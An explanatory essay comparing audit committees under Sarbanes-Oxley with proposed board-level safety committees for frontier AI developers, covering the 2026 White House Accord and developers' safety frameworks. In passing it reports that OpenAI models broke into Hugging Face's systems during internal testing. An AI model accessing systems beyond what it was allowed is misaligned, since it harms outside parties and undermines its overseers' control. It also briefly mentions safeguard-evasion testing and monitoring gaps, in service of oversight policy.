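# How overseeing financial reports differs from overseeing the deployment of frontier AI

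## What does an audit committee do, and who wants to copy it for AI?

An audit committee is a small group of company directors who oversee the company's financial reporting and the outside accounting firm that audits it. US law requires nearly every company listed on a stock exchange to have one, and bars the company's executives from serving on it. The law does this because managers have a conflict of interest. Investors judge them by the accounts they prepare, and before 2002 managers often chose and paid the auditor as well. The auditor now reports to the committee, whose members have less to gain from making the figures look good.

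Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, have a similar conflict of interest. They build the models, run most of the safety tests themselves and decide when to deploy, while competing with one another. Lawyers and policymakers have looked to financial reporting for a remedy, and in September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord with the same basic structure: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. How well the comparison holds depends on exactly what an audit committee does and how much of the work other institutions do for it.

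### The committee's powers

The modern committee dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 301 of the Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, to make the stock exchanges refuse any company whose audit committee fell short of certain minimum requirements. The SEC did so in 2003 through Rule 10A-3. A company that ignores the rule therefore risks losing its listing, and with it easy access to public investors' money. The rule and some neighbouring sections of the Act give the committee these features:

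- Every member must be an independent director. A member may take no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond the pay for board service, and may not be an "affiliated person", which roughly means someone who controls the company or answers to those who do. A director who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares is safe from that label.
- The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, and it can replace the firm. The auditor reports directly to the committee. When the auditor and management disagree about how to report something, the committee settles it.
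- The committee must approve in advance the other services that the auditor sells to the company, such as tax advice, apart from a small exception for minor work. The Act bans some services outright. Bookkeeping is one, since a firm that kept the books would end up auditing itself.
- There must be a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing, and employees must be able to use it confidentially and anonymously.
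- The committee may hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company has to pay for them, and for the auditor, in amounts that the committee decides.
- The company must disclose whether the committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if it has none, explain why. The law does not actually demand an expert. It relies on the embarrassment of admitting that there isn't one.

An audit committee's members are part-time directors. Their job is to choose, pay and question the people who prepare and audit the accounts, not to do that work themselves. A few people can do this job part-time only because an extensive system supports them.

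### The machinery around the committee

First, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and they can go to prison if they knowingly make a false certification. Management must also assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent or detect errors and breaches of its own rules. For example, a company might require two signatures on a large payment or compare its books with the bank's records every month.

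The rules for a company's accounts come from outside the company. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), an independent non-profit body, writes generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The SEC has treated FASB's standards as authoritative since 1973, and Sarbanes-Oxley gave that practice a clearer legal basis, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024). That document is a chapter of the AI accountability report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. The SEC may recognise a private standard-setter only if it meets certain criteria, one of which is attention to keeping standards current as business changes. The SEC also keeps the power to write accounting rules itself, so it could take the work back from FASB.

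An outside accounting firm then audits the statements against GAAP. The firm gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the statements contain no material error, which is an error important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. At larger companies the firm also gives an opinion on the internal controls. NTIA, drawing on a comment from the accounting firm PwC, describes audits as reviews of management's certified claims about both the controls and the figures. Because management first signs written claims, the auditor has something definite to test.

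The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation created by Sarbanes-Oxley, oversees the auditors of public companies. It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines those that fall short. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it regularly finds deficient audits. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget. The SEC can also bring cases against companies, executives and auditors, and it can seek to bar individuals from running a public company again.

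NTIA judges that this system has been "relatively effective" in giving assurance about audited accounts, though the agency acknowledges criticism of auditing standards and of the PCAOB. It gives no measure of effectiveness, so its judgment is best read as a fair statement of official opinion.

### One sale, from error to correction

Suppose a maker of machine tools reports revenue of $1 billion and a pre-tax profit of $100 million. On 30 December its sales director ships $40 million worth of machines to a distributor. He also signs a side letter under which the distributor pays only for the machines it sells and returns the rest. The finance department never sees the letter, so it books the full $40 million as December revenue, along with $12 million of profit. Under GAAP, a company records revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer. The distributor is only holding the machines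 on the maker's behalf, so the $40 million does not belong in the year's accounts.

The first check that could catch the mistake is an internal control. Someone in finance compares each large contract with the shipping record and asks the sales staff to confirm in writing that no other terms exist. The control fails because the sales director lies. The two top executives, who don't know about the letter, certify the annual report.

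The auditor has the next chance to catch the error. Large shipments in the last days of a year are a familiar source of trouble, so the audit team picks out the biggest and writes to the customers to confirm the terms. If the distributor mentions the side letter in its reply, the auditor will ask management to take the sale out of the accounts. If management argues that the machines are bound to sell, the dispute goes to the audit committee, and the auditor can withhold a clean opinion if the figure stays. If the sale is removed at this stage, the accounts change before any investor sees them and the error does almost no harm.

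In the other version, the distributor's reply leaves the letter out, and the company publishes the accounts. In May a warehouse clerk notices machines coming back and reports it through the complaints channel. The committee hires lawyers and forensic accountants, who answer to it and not to the managers under suspicion, and they find the letter in an old email. Without the sale, revenue drops to $960 million and profit to $88 million. A 12 per cent fall in profit would matter to a reasonable investor, so the error is material. Once the company concludes that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, it has four business days to say so in a public filing. It then corrects and republishes the accounts, which is called a restatement.

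Management has to withdraw its earlier claim that the controls worked. Exchange rules require the company to recover bonus pay that its executive officers received because of the wrong figures. The PCAOB may review the audit file at its next inspection and ask why the team accepted the distributor's reply. The SEC may sue the sales director, the company or both.

The correction was possible because a written rule fixed when a sale counts and a document showed what the parties had really agreed. It also helped that the accounts could be corrected late. Investors who bought shares between the report and the notice may have lost money, but the company could still publish the right number five months later. No one in the chain had to decide whether the company should be selling machine tools.

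### The first proposals for AI

PwC was among the organisations that urged the US government to start from this model. When NTIA asked the public how to hold AI developers to account, the firm answered that financial reporting offered "a valuable skeleton and helpful scaffolding" for an AI framework, and called the system the gold standard for making company-specific information reliable. PwC is one of the world's largest sellers of audits and would presumably profit from a new kind, so its enthusiasm needs some discounting. But the firm accurately described the system as "a child of crisis". The crash of 1929 led to the first requirements for public companies to report and be audited, and the collapse of Enron and others led to management's duty to report on internal controls.

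From the comments as a whole NTIA put together several ideas for possible adoption:

- A body like the PCAOB would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on their conflicts of interest.
- Public companies that develop or use AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and an auditor would attest to the assessment, as happens now with financial reporting.
- Auditors would disclose the terms of their engagement and their methods, because an "AI audit" can mean many things and answer quite different questions.
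- Companies and regulators would work together on risk management. SIFMA, the trade association of the securities industry, held up its own members' dealings with their regulators as an example.
- A federal regulator with authority across all sectors would oversee how companies apply AI standards.

None of these ideas involves a board committee. They concern the wider system of oversight, especially the parts that oversee the auditors, and have little to do with boards. The second idea also applies only to public companies, so in March 2024 it would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both private.

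*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), examines whether the unusual corporate structures of three private developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, serve the public purposes written into them. It concludes that the structures are full of conflicts and calls for an amendment to corporate law that would require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Using corporate law makes sense because it can reach private companies, whereas Rule 10A-3 works through the stock exchanges and doesn't cover companies that have never listed their shares.

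Fan and Nguyen's main example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By 22 November, Altman was back as chief executive and a new board was in place. Fan and Nguyen attribute the friction to OpenAI's combination of a non-profit with a profit-making business.

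They also describe the norm at venture-backed companies, where investors require board seats as a condition of funding and a few investment firms often hold most of the votes. Directors who represent these investors would struggle to pass the independence test that Rule 10A-3 applies to audit committees, so a mandatory safety committee with a similar test would be a real change for such boards.

It is less clear whether the OpenAI episode supports the remedy. The board that dismissed Altman had formal authority over the whole company, which is more than any committee would have, and it still lost because the staff and a large business partner could leave. Legal backing would give a committee a more secure position in the company, but it would not stop the engineers from leaving. This is also a single, extreme case, so it can show that formal power may fail under pressure, but not how often.

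A panel that advises the SEC, the Investor Advisory Committee, has made a milder proposal. In 2025 it recommended that public companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Crowell & Moring. Much like the disclosure about financial experts, this would make a company describe its own arrangements in public.

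### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adopts the board committee and places it above three other layers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* explains, so later White House statements list SpaceX as the signatory. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his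 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the Accord followed a run of scandals. In July, OpenAI revealed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. But the Accord is a page of promises, while the statute that followed Enron includes prison terms.

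Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The signatories describe four "layers of controls and audits". First, each company will run "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" during both training and deployment. Alignment roughly means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that problems are fixed. Third, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls. Fourth, each company will "designate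 an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee these teams and auditors, receive their reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The signatories also agreed to meet in order to "establish standards and best practices". They added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Two months later, on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The resulting White House statement, reported by the broadcaster CNA (2026), set dates for the work. Each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies were to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet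 by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

The order of this timetable is odd. At a listed company, the audit committee chooses the auditor, and controls and accounting rules are already in place when the auditor arrives. Under the December dates, an AI company could hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due and a month before the committee has to meet. A company could still follow the better order, for instance by letting an existing board committee pick the auditor, but the dates do not require it. The auditor's job is also somewhat unclear, because under the Accord the auditor would assess whether controls work, while under the December statement it would "monitor model safety", which is a much larger task.

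### The Accord beside the financial system

The four layers match the inner half of the financial system quite closely, and the match gets worse further from the company.

| Function | Financial reporting | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Running the controls | Management, which assesses them yearly and certifies the accounts | The company; no executive has to certify anything |
| Checking from inside | Internal audit department, where the company has one | Internal team |
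| Checking from outside | Registered accounting firm, on the accounts and often on the controls | External auditor or evaluator, on the controls |
| Overseeing the checks | Audit committee, which appoints and pays the auditor | Independent board committee, with no stated power to appoint or pay |
| Writing the rules | FASB for accounts, PCAOB for audits | The signatories, in meetings with one another |
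| Inspecting the auditors | PCAOB | Nobody |
| Enforcing | SEC and the stock exchanges | Nobody |

Even in the upper rows, the likeness is partial. An accounting firm's main opinion is on the financial statements, and its opinion on the controls supports that. The Accord has a counterpart for the controls but none for the statements. It does not require a company to publish a signed account of how dangerous a model is, which an auditor could then confirm or dispute. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control at a company operates as intended, and nobody outside would learn whether the model was safe to use. The committee is also less fully defined than an audit committee. The four layers include no definition of "independent", no complaints channel, no budget for advisers and no limit on what else the auditor may sell to the company.

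The Accord's signatories promised standards, but the companies that have to follow those standards will also write them. The Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each of the six companies could hire a different auditor who tests in a different way. Crowell & Moring add that competitors who meet regularly to agree on standards may face antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A standard-setter independent of the companies and overseen by a regulator, as FASB is, would probably reduce both the antitrust risk and the conflict of interest.

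Nobody inspects the auditors, either. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers a large accounting firm, a specialist laboratory or a new consultancy, and none of them needs a licence. NTIA listed a body like the PCAOB first among its ideas in 2024, but the signatories did not adopt it. Some states have started to regulate AI audits. Crowell & Moring report that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois has required safety audits.

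When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster," according to Common Dreams. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start, which is probably the best case for it. Companies can form teams and hire auditors in three months, whereas a statute takes longer, and Congress could later write into law whatever worked. But a company that found the audits awkward could stop them just when they mattered.

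Existing law fills a little of the gap. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an outside audit and then skipped it might face action by the Federal Trade Commission. Such a case would mainly concern whether the company had told the truth about its audit, rather than whether the model was safe.

American auditing was once in a somewhat similar position. Until 2002 the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and its firms reviewed one another's work. Congress ended that after Enron by creating the PCAOB. Even the old system had stronger legal backing than the Accord has, since federal law had required audits of public companies since the 1930s and the SEC could punish false accounts. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put many of the Accord's principles into law, including risk management, corporate governance and third-party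 evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. The administration's next step is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI from its Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group. Trump announced the group on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the six companies' target date for their board committees to have met.

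## Against what standard would a safety committee judge?

GAAP already defined when a sale counts before the dispute at the machine-tool maker began, so the audit committee didn't have to decide that for itself. The company, the auditor and the SEC could all look up the same rule. No such rule exists for most of what a safety committee would judge. The committee's main reference is the developer's safety framework, a policy in which the company itself states which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards each one requires.

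### What GAAP gives the committee

When a chief executive and the board disagree about the accounts, the chief executive cannot change the accounting standard before the year ends, because an outside body sets it. FASB does revise its standards, but it publishes a draft, invites comments and sets a date from which companies must follow the new version. Competitors follow the same standards, so an investor can compare one machine-tool maker with another.

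GAAP only governs how a company describes its business. A company may borrow recklessly or sell at a loss and still comply with GAAP, as long as its accounts show this fairly. Investors then decide whether they want the shares. An audit committee can therefore apply GAAP perfectly without saying how much risk the company should take.

### Which errors count

Every large company's accounts contain some mistakes, and companies need not apply GAAP to immaterial items. For years many companies and auditors relied on a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 per cent was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as self-dealing by senior managers. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) states that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". According to the SEC's announcement of the bulletin, some companies had been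 using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings.

The staff's example is a 4 per cent overstatement of net income, worth 2 cents a share. A company with 100 million shares might earn $50 million, or 50 cents a share, but report $52 million, or 52 cents. Under the 5 per cent rule, this error would not count as material. But if analysts expected 51 cents and executives receive a bonus for reaching that figure, the error turns a missed forecast into a beaten one and triggers the bonus. A reasonable investor would want to know that, so the $2 million error is probably material.

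The staff listed other circumstances that can make a small error material, such as turning a loss into a profit, hiding a breach of loan terms or concealing an unlawful transaction. A company must also add its errors together. Three overstatements of 2 per cent might each look harmless, but together they inflate profit by 6 per cent. And if managers deliberately push profit up to just short of the 5 per cent line, that is evidence they thought the amount would matter to investors.

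The SEC staff still accept the percentage as a first step, and they allow more leeway for a figure that nobody can measure precisely, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, than for one that a company can count. This leaves management a good deal of discretion. Companies often defend errors well above 5 per cent by arguing that profit was unusually low that year, and the SEC usually defers to them.

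AI companies have no agreed test of this kind for safety failures. Under the Accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes "any issues identified", large or small. Suppose a monitoring system misses 4 per cent of dangerous requests. The failure may be minor if the misses are scattered and the same users get caught on their next attempt, but if the misses all come from one trick that anyone can repeat, the control offers almost no protection against a determined user. The staff's approach to materiality would work quite well here, since a committee could start with the percentage and then decide based on the circumstances. But the accounting test is defined by the interests of a reasonable investor, and that standard wouldn't apply to safety failures.

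### The same result under two frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both classify models by what they could help someone do, and set safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and others for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. The two companies' wording on weapons looks similar, but differences emerge when one tries to apply it.

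| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known threat | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |
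| Response | Strong safeguards before outside release, and strong security | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones |
| Higher threshold | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human help | The model replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of a few hundred leading specialists to develop a novel weapon |
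| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Response | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Extend present protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat |

In an invented trial, 60 biology graduates attempt the laboratory steps for producing a known pathogen. Three of the 30 with only 2021 tools succeed, compared with 12 of the 30 who also have the model. OpenAI would probably class the model as High. Whether it meets Anthropic's threshold is less clear, because the trial stopped at production, while the threshold also covers deployment and applies only to weapons with catastrophic potential. The judgment also depends on the comparison used. If a third group had used last year's AI model and nine had succeeded, someone at Anthropic could argue that the new model adds little. That argument wouldn't work under OpenAI's standard, because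 its baseline is fixed at 2021.

At the higher level, the difference in response matters more than the difference in wording. Suppose a team of recent PhDs with a few million dollars uses a model to design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, work that would otherwise need a world-class specialist. Both companies would probably say that the model had crossed their upper threshold. OpenAI's framework then calls for halting development until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Anthropic plans to apply its existing type of protection to more uses and to warn policymakers. If development continued, a safety committee at OpenAI would ask why, while one at Anthropic might find that everyone had followed the policy.

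OpenAI's framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table has no row for them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It relied on internal tests from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Given the same evidence about one of its own models, Anthropic could still have held the model back, but its directors would have had no written cyber threshold to cite.

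### Rules that the company can rewrite

A framework would be a more useful standard if it did not keep changing. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026, and five of the nine appeared in less than five months of 2026. Many of the changes are small, and the company explains them in public, but it has dropped the most important rule in the original policy.

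According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry recommendations alone. It reasons that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones may take the lead.

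The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that it classes as "highly capable", and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also commits to delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A committee applying either rule would have to assess competitors' secret work, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to do that.

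Critics objected to the change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger TheZvi relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. The delay is evidence that the company can act cautiously without a rule. But it doesn't help a committee much, because if management had decided against the delay, the directors could not have said that it was breaking a commitment.

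OpenAI has also loosened its rules and tied some of them to its rivals' behaviour. Before April 2025 it had said it would not release a model with more than "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical cyber threshold. The new monitoring accompanying the rewrite added about 20 per cent to computing overhead, so this revision may well make the rules stricter. An audit committee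 would still be alarmed to learn that a company was rewriting its revenue rule while discussing its largest sale of the year.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a definition can shift. The company wants to know when AI has begun to speed up its own development dramatically, and it has changed the test repeatedly:

- In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.
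- In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress.
- In April 2026 it made clear that "doubling the rate of progress" meant the progress of AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers.
- In July 2026 it excluded cases in which the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI.

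The July change could determine whether a committee finds that the threshold has been crossed. If ordinary research were running out of easy gains, so that progress would fall to half its old pace without AI, AI tools could double it and restore the old pace. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not have been crossed. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect an explosion. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

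By November, Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an SEC filing in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A document published a day earlier with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but under the policy, a duty to obtain outside review depends partly on whether a *model* has met the threshold, so directors could reasonably disagree about whether that duty now applies.

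Developers also judge their own compliance. After its first year with the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some standard techniques out of certain tests, and had not designed one set to establish the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. There are decent reasons for both changes, including that rushed tests may be worse, and the company deserves some credit for publishing its failures. But if an outside body had set the standard, Anthropic would have needed that body's agreement to change it.

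More recently, the company set itself the goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such weaknesses. The company assessed the result in its own report, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), and declared success in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal is fairly demanding and specific, and Anthropic may well have met it, but an audit committee would not let the finance department set its own standard and judge whether it had met it.

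### What the public standards settle

Three documents from outside the companies come closest to a shared standard. They help with procedure but don't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, leave a safety margin, and report to the EU's AI Office. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This improves on the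 American frameworks because a company that signs cannot leave cyberattacks or manipulation out of its assessment. The company still proposes what level of risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge its proposal and the Act provides for fines.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A company that follows it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, carries out internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier can check that the company does these things and issue a certificate. But each company sets its own objectives and risk criteria, so two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model. A certificate confirms that a company has an orderly way of managing its AI, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe.

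The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide that groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A safety committee could use it as a list of questions, such as who is responsible for a risk and how the company measures it, but would have to work out the answers itself.

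California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would therefore count as catastrophic under the law but fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

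### Disagreeing about facts and about risk

A better standard could settle some disputes in a safety committee but not others. Suppose two directors agree that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. One would still release it because it will speed up medical research, and the other would not. Further testing won't resolve their dispute, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two other directors might both accept a risk of 2 in 10,000 but disagree about whether the true risk is 2 in 10,000 or 50 in 10,000. Better evidence could settle that dispute, if evaluations can supply it.

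In financial reporting, the committee rarely has to debate how much risk is acceptable, because investors can decide that for themselves once they have honest accounts. A perfect GAAP for AI could make developers describe danger using the same terms, baselines and definitions, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is too much. Regulators set such limits in other industries. US aviation guidance, for instance, treats a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system as tolerable only if its probability is around one in a billion or less per flight hour.

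OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't define "sufficiently". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company gives no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems right as far as a committee is concerned. A director can ask whether the safeguards exist and how often they fail, but can't judge whether they are sufficient until somebody defines the term.

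Some arguments fall between fact and value. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to private company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but differed from it in thinking it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Part of this may be a factual dispute about how much AI was speeding up research. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A standard-setter could probably help most, and fastest, by specifying what has to be measured and against what baseline, which would not require it to decide how much risk the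 public should bear.

### Accounting began without a rulebook

The contrast with accounting is limited, because audits also became mandatory before accounting principles were codified. US law began to require audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933 and 1934. Auditors then worked from professional custom and a short list of principles that the accounting profession had agreed with the New York Stock Exchange. In 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used principles without "substantial authoritative support". A committee of accountants began issuing bulletins on particular questions in 1939, a second body took over in 1959, and FASB followed in 1973. FASB gathered the scattered rules into a single codification only in 2009.

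So AI audits need not wait until the standards are finished. Regular financial audits probably helped to produce accounting standards, since each dispute showed where a rule was missing. But auditors in the 1930s had two advantages that AI auditors lack. Bookkeeping was centuries old, so people broadly agreed on what a ledger should show. And the SEC could refuse accounts it considered misleading, even before the detailed rules existed. Under the Accord, nobody outside the companies has that power.

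Codified accounting rules still require judgement. Banks must estimate how much they will lose on loans that borrowers are still repaying. A bank with $10 billion in loans sets aside $200 million if it expects to lose 2 per cent over their lifetime, and $300 million if it expects to lose 3 per cent. An auditor might find both estimates reasonable, even though the $100 million difference could wipe out a year's profit. Fair values can also require judgement. A share that trades every day has a market price, but a company may have to value an unusual asset with no market using a model and its own assumptions.

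In these cases, GAAP fixes the quantity that the company has to estimate and makes it disclose how it arrived at the figure. The bank can't choose to estimate only next month's losses. Some borrowers default every year, so an auditor can compare old estimates with what happened. A developer that estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic may never learn whether the right figure was 1 in 100, because such a pandemic may never happen. Both fields require judgement, but accountants get far more chances to find out that theirs was poor.

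### Auditing a company against its own claims

Until a common standard exists, an auditor could check whether a developer's claims about itself are true. A central proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is for outside experts with deep access to private information to verify companies' safety and security claims. This is a practical starting point because many claims are already specific enough to test. For example, Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which an auditor could check in an afternoon.

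The weakness of auditing companies against their own claims is that they choose what to claim. Suppose one developer states that it tests every model for biological risk before release. Another states that, in a defined trial, its safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a known pathogen. The first developer can hardly fail to meet its claim, while the second's could prove embarrassingly false. If both receive a clean report, the auditor has rewarded the one that said less. Verifying a trivial claim is nearly useless, and companies have a reason to make their claims more trivial when audits carry consequences.

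The four "assurance levels" that Brundage and colleagues propose do not solve this problem on their own. At a higher level, the auditor has seen more and relied less on the company's word, so the conclusion is more trustworthy, but the claim being audited is no more demanding. An auditor could in principle rule out any material deception by a company that had promised very little.

Brundage and colleagues go further than checking claims. The auditors they propose would also judge companies against regulations and industry best practice, and could choose their own measures instead of being limited to the tests a company prefers. This helps considerably where practice is settled, as in parts of computer security. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so best practice is mostly what those few companies do, and if they all relax a safeguard, the standard may fall too. The proposal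 therefore includes a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke auditors' accreditation. It would presumably also have to decide what an adequate audit covers, and so could stop companies from limiting audits to easy claims.

Some of the companies say they want outsiders to play a larger part. Anthropic writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for similar legislation. Mathur reports that these include mandatory risk assessments and testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block releases if they judge the risk unacceptable. Such legislation would address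 both missing pieces, the common description of risk and the limit on how much of it to allow, though its quality would depend on who wrote the details.

A smaller first step would be to standardize what developers must report, as accounting does. Financial claims are worth auditing because a company cannot choose which ones to make. It must report its revenue, debts and losses even when they make it look bad. A law or an independent board could likewise require every frontier developer to state, for each major risk, what its model can do compared with a fixed baseline, how often the safeguards failed in testing, and what evidence counts against its claims. A safety committee could then hold management to these requirements, even if legislators had not yet agreed on how much risk to permit.

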